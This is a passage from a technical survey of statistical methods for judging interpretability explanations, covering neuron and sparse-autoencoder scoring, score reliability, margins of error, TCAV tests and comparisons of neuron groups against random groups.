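Judging an explanation only on a neuron's top examples favours vague explanations, because it measures only recall, which can't fall when more inputs are labelled as showing the concept. Accuracy fails to catch wrong labels mainly because most neurons and features fire rarely. Suppose a neuron fires on exactly the one input in 2,000 that shows its concept. Wrongly labelling one more input lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.95%, but it lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67 and overlap from 1 to 0.5.

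The last two rows use the same formula on different inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues found a similar gap on neurons with known concepts, where the score for ranking correct explanations above wrong ones fell from 0.88 to 0.66 (out of 1) with top-and-random sampling. Top-and-random sampling used only 50 inputs per neuron, so the smaller sample may explain some of the drop. The checks are a minimum standard, since a method can pass them and still have other faults.

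### Features of sparse autoencoders

Researchers have largely moved from using the examples that activate a neuron or feature most strongly to sampling examples across its activation range. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) both have a language model write an explanation, then test how well that explanation predicts activity on other examples.

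| | *Transcoders* | *Massive Activations* |
|---|---|---|
| Examples for writing | 40, four from each tenth of the range | Up to 10 top examples and five from each quarter |
| Active examples for testing | 50, five from each tenth | Up to 50 across the quarters |
| Inactive examples for testing | 50 | 50 random, and up to 50 on which a similar feature fires |

When a concept is rare, random inactive text seldom resembles it enough to reveal that an explanation is too broad. Inactive examples on which a similar feature fires address this problem. *Massive Activations* also takes the examples for writing explanations and those for testing them from separate articles.

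#### How stable the scores are

A good sampling design doesn't guarantee a stable score. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues rescored about 250 features per experiment, changing one part of the procedure at a time. In simulation, a language model predicts the feature's activation on each token. In detection, it judges whether a whole excerpt activates the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes fuzzing as detection at the level of tokens.

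The table gives the intraclass correlation for features of Pythia-160M. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Model that writes the explanation | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
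| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

A feature's score may reasonably differ between kinds of text, but it shouldn't change much with a new random draw from the same text. For detection, the reliability of 0.18 has a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.23. By the standard formula for averaging repeated measurements, a researcher would need about 14 draws per feature to raise it to 0.75, the usual standard for good reliability. For simulation, reliability is about zero, so there is no clear reason to expect averaging to help.

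Scores averaged over many features were much steadier, so the instability mainly affects claims about individual features. The random draw explained 59% of the variation in simulation scores, while autoencoder design explained less than 7%. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation on several draws and reporting the intraclass correlation.

#### Scoring without reading the explanation

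The test examples can also reveal the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The software had cut most active examples so that the strongest activation fell on the ninth of 17 tokens. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over active and inactive examples, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the explanations.

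The stored runs don't include the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code. If the marks on inactive examples were in random places, the rule would score 88.0%, and its lead would no longer be clear. But a rule that only counts the marks scored 96.9%, and it doesn't depend on their positions. There is no evidence that the language models used either cue, but a score of 83.8% is weak evidence for an explanation when a rule that ignores the explanation scores higher.

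Chen addresses this by cutting the text at random places and repeating the test with the explanations shuffled among features. On 49 features, the average correlation between one commercial model's predictions and the real activations was 0.33, and it fell to 0.01 after shuffling. The shuffle is a useful null model because it keeps the text, the activations and the scorer and removes only the match between feature and explanation. It does not test whether training produced the feature, since automated scores can also be high for autoencoders trained on random networks.

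### Margins of error for explanations

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive margins of error that allow for a search over many concepts. With probability at least 1 − δ, every concept's measured score is within this distance of its true score:

margin = √[ln(2 × number of concepts / δ) / (2 × number of inputs that count)]

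Which inputs count depends on the measure. Suppose a researcher tests the date neuron on 10,000 sentences, and it fires on 500 of them, including 100 of the 200 that contain dates. The table gives 95% margins of error. It uses the earlier definitions of precision and recall; Yan and colleagues swap the two definitions.

| Measure | Inputs that count | Margin, one concept | Margin, 1,000 concepts |
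|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| Recall | 500 | 0.061 | 0.103 |
| Precision | 200 | 0.096 | 0.163 |
| Overlap | 600 | 0.055 | 0.094 |

Searching 1,000 concepts makes each margin only 1.7 times as wide, but the rarity of the concept widens it much more. The formula also guarantees that the chosen concept's true score is at most two margins below the best concept's, which is 0.19 for overlap. The date concept's overlap is only 100 / 600 = 0.17, so the guarantee would permit a concept with no overlap. Accuracy has the smallest margin but fails both label tests, so a precisely estimated score isn't necessarily informative.

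They also resampled the images 100 times and chose a concept for each neuron each time. For the classifier ResNet-50, *Network Dissection* chose a neuron's most common concept in 79% of resamples on average. For the newer ConvNeXt, the average was 28%, and it took about seven concepts per neuron to cover 90% of the resamples, so reporting that set is more honest than reporting one label.

The paper gives a formula for the probability that the set contains the right concept, but the proof assumes that the 100 resamples are independent. They all come from one collection of images, so an unrepresentative collection could bias all of them. The proof also assumes that the right concept is on the list and beats every other concept by a known margin. The sets are therefore better evidence that a result is stable than that it is correct.

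### Directions built from examples

A concept may correspond to a direction, meaning a weighted mixture of neurons, instead of a single neuron. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a test for this called TCAV. To ask whether stripes matter to a classifier's recognition of zebras, a researcher collects images of stripes and a set of random images. A linear classifier learns to separate their activations in one layer, and the concept direction points from the random side to the striped side. The researcher then calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra":

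TCAV score = (zebra images for which the step raises the zebra score) / (all zebra images)

Any set of images yields a direction, which may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore train the linear classifier repeatedly, typically 500 times, with new random images each time. They then use a two-sided t-test, with a Bonferroni correction for two tests, to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" scored high as a concept for zebras but failed this test.

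The test is easier to pass than it looks. If the 500 scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.009, and a mean of 0.53 gives a p-value below 0.001. Every repetition also uses the same concept images. If the striped images happen to show more grass, all 500 directions may point partly towards grass, and the scores will be consistent partly because of the grass.

A stricter test would replace the concept images with 99 sets of random images, each containing as many images as the striped set, and calculate the mean score for each set. If the striped set's mean is further from 0.5 than the mean of every random set, the p-value is 1/100. This test treats the set of images as the sampling unit. It doesn't solve the grass problem, because that would require striped images from several unrelated sources.

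Adding more random images doesn't solve this either. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) analyses how directions stabilise as random images are added and the concept images stay fixed. *α-TCAV* (2026) notes that the variance of the direction is inversely proportional to the number of random images, but the variance of the TCAV score need not be. The score depends only on whether a step along the direction has a positive effect for each image, so a tiny change in direction can change the result for images where the effect is close to zero.

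### Groups of neurons against random groups

A group of neurons may also have a role. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, divided image classifiers into groups of strongly connected or correlated neurons. They removed each group and measured the fall in accuracy, then did the same for 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. This comparison controls for the effects of group size and layer.

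A group that does more damage than all 19 random ones ranks first out of 20, so no single group can have a p-value below 0.05. The researchers therefore combined the ranks across each network:

Fisher statistic = average of −ln[(rank − 0.5) / 20]

Random groups would average 0.98. The researchers converted each result into a p-value and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a 5% false discovery rate across networks, measures and grouping methods. They also calculated an effect measure that is above 1 when removing a typical group does more damage than removing a random one.

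| Network (groups based on weights across the whole network) | Fisher statistic | Effect measure |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, trained on ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 |
| VGG, trained on CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 |

In the first network, both results suggest that the groups matter more than random ones. In the second, one result suggests that they matter more and the other that they matter less. This can happen because the Fisher statistic gives most weight to the top ranks. If 30% of groups ranked first and the other 70% ranked last, the statistic would be 1.12, above the chance level, although most groups would matter less than any of their random counterparts. The CIFAR-10 result therefore supports the claim that some of these groups are unusually important, but not that the groups are usually important.

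The p-values also assume that the groups are independent, but groups from the same layer share test images, and a neuron assigned to one group can't be in another. Hod and colleagues recommend the method for finding groups worth studying, since it doesn't identify what a group does.
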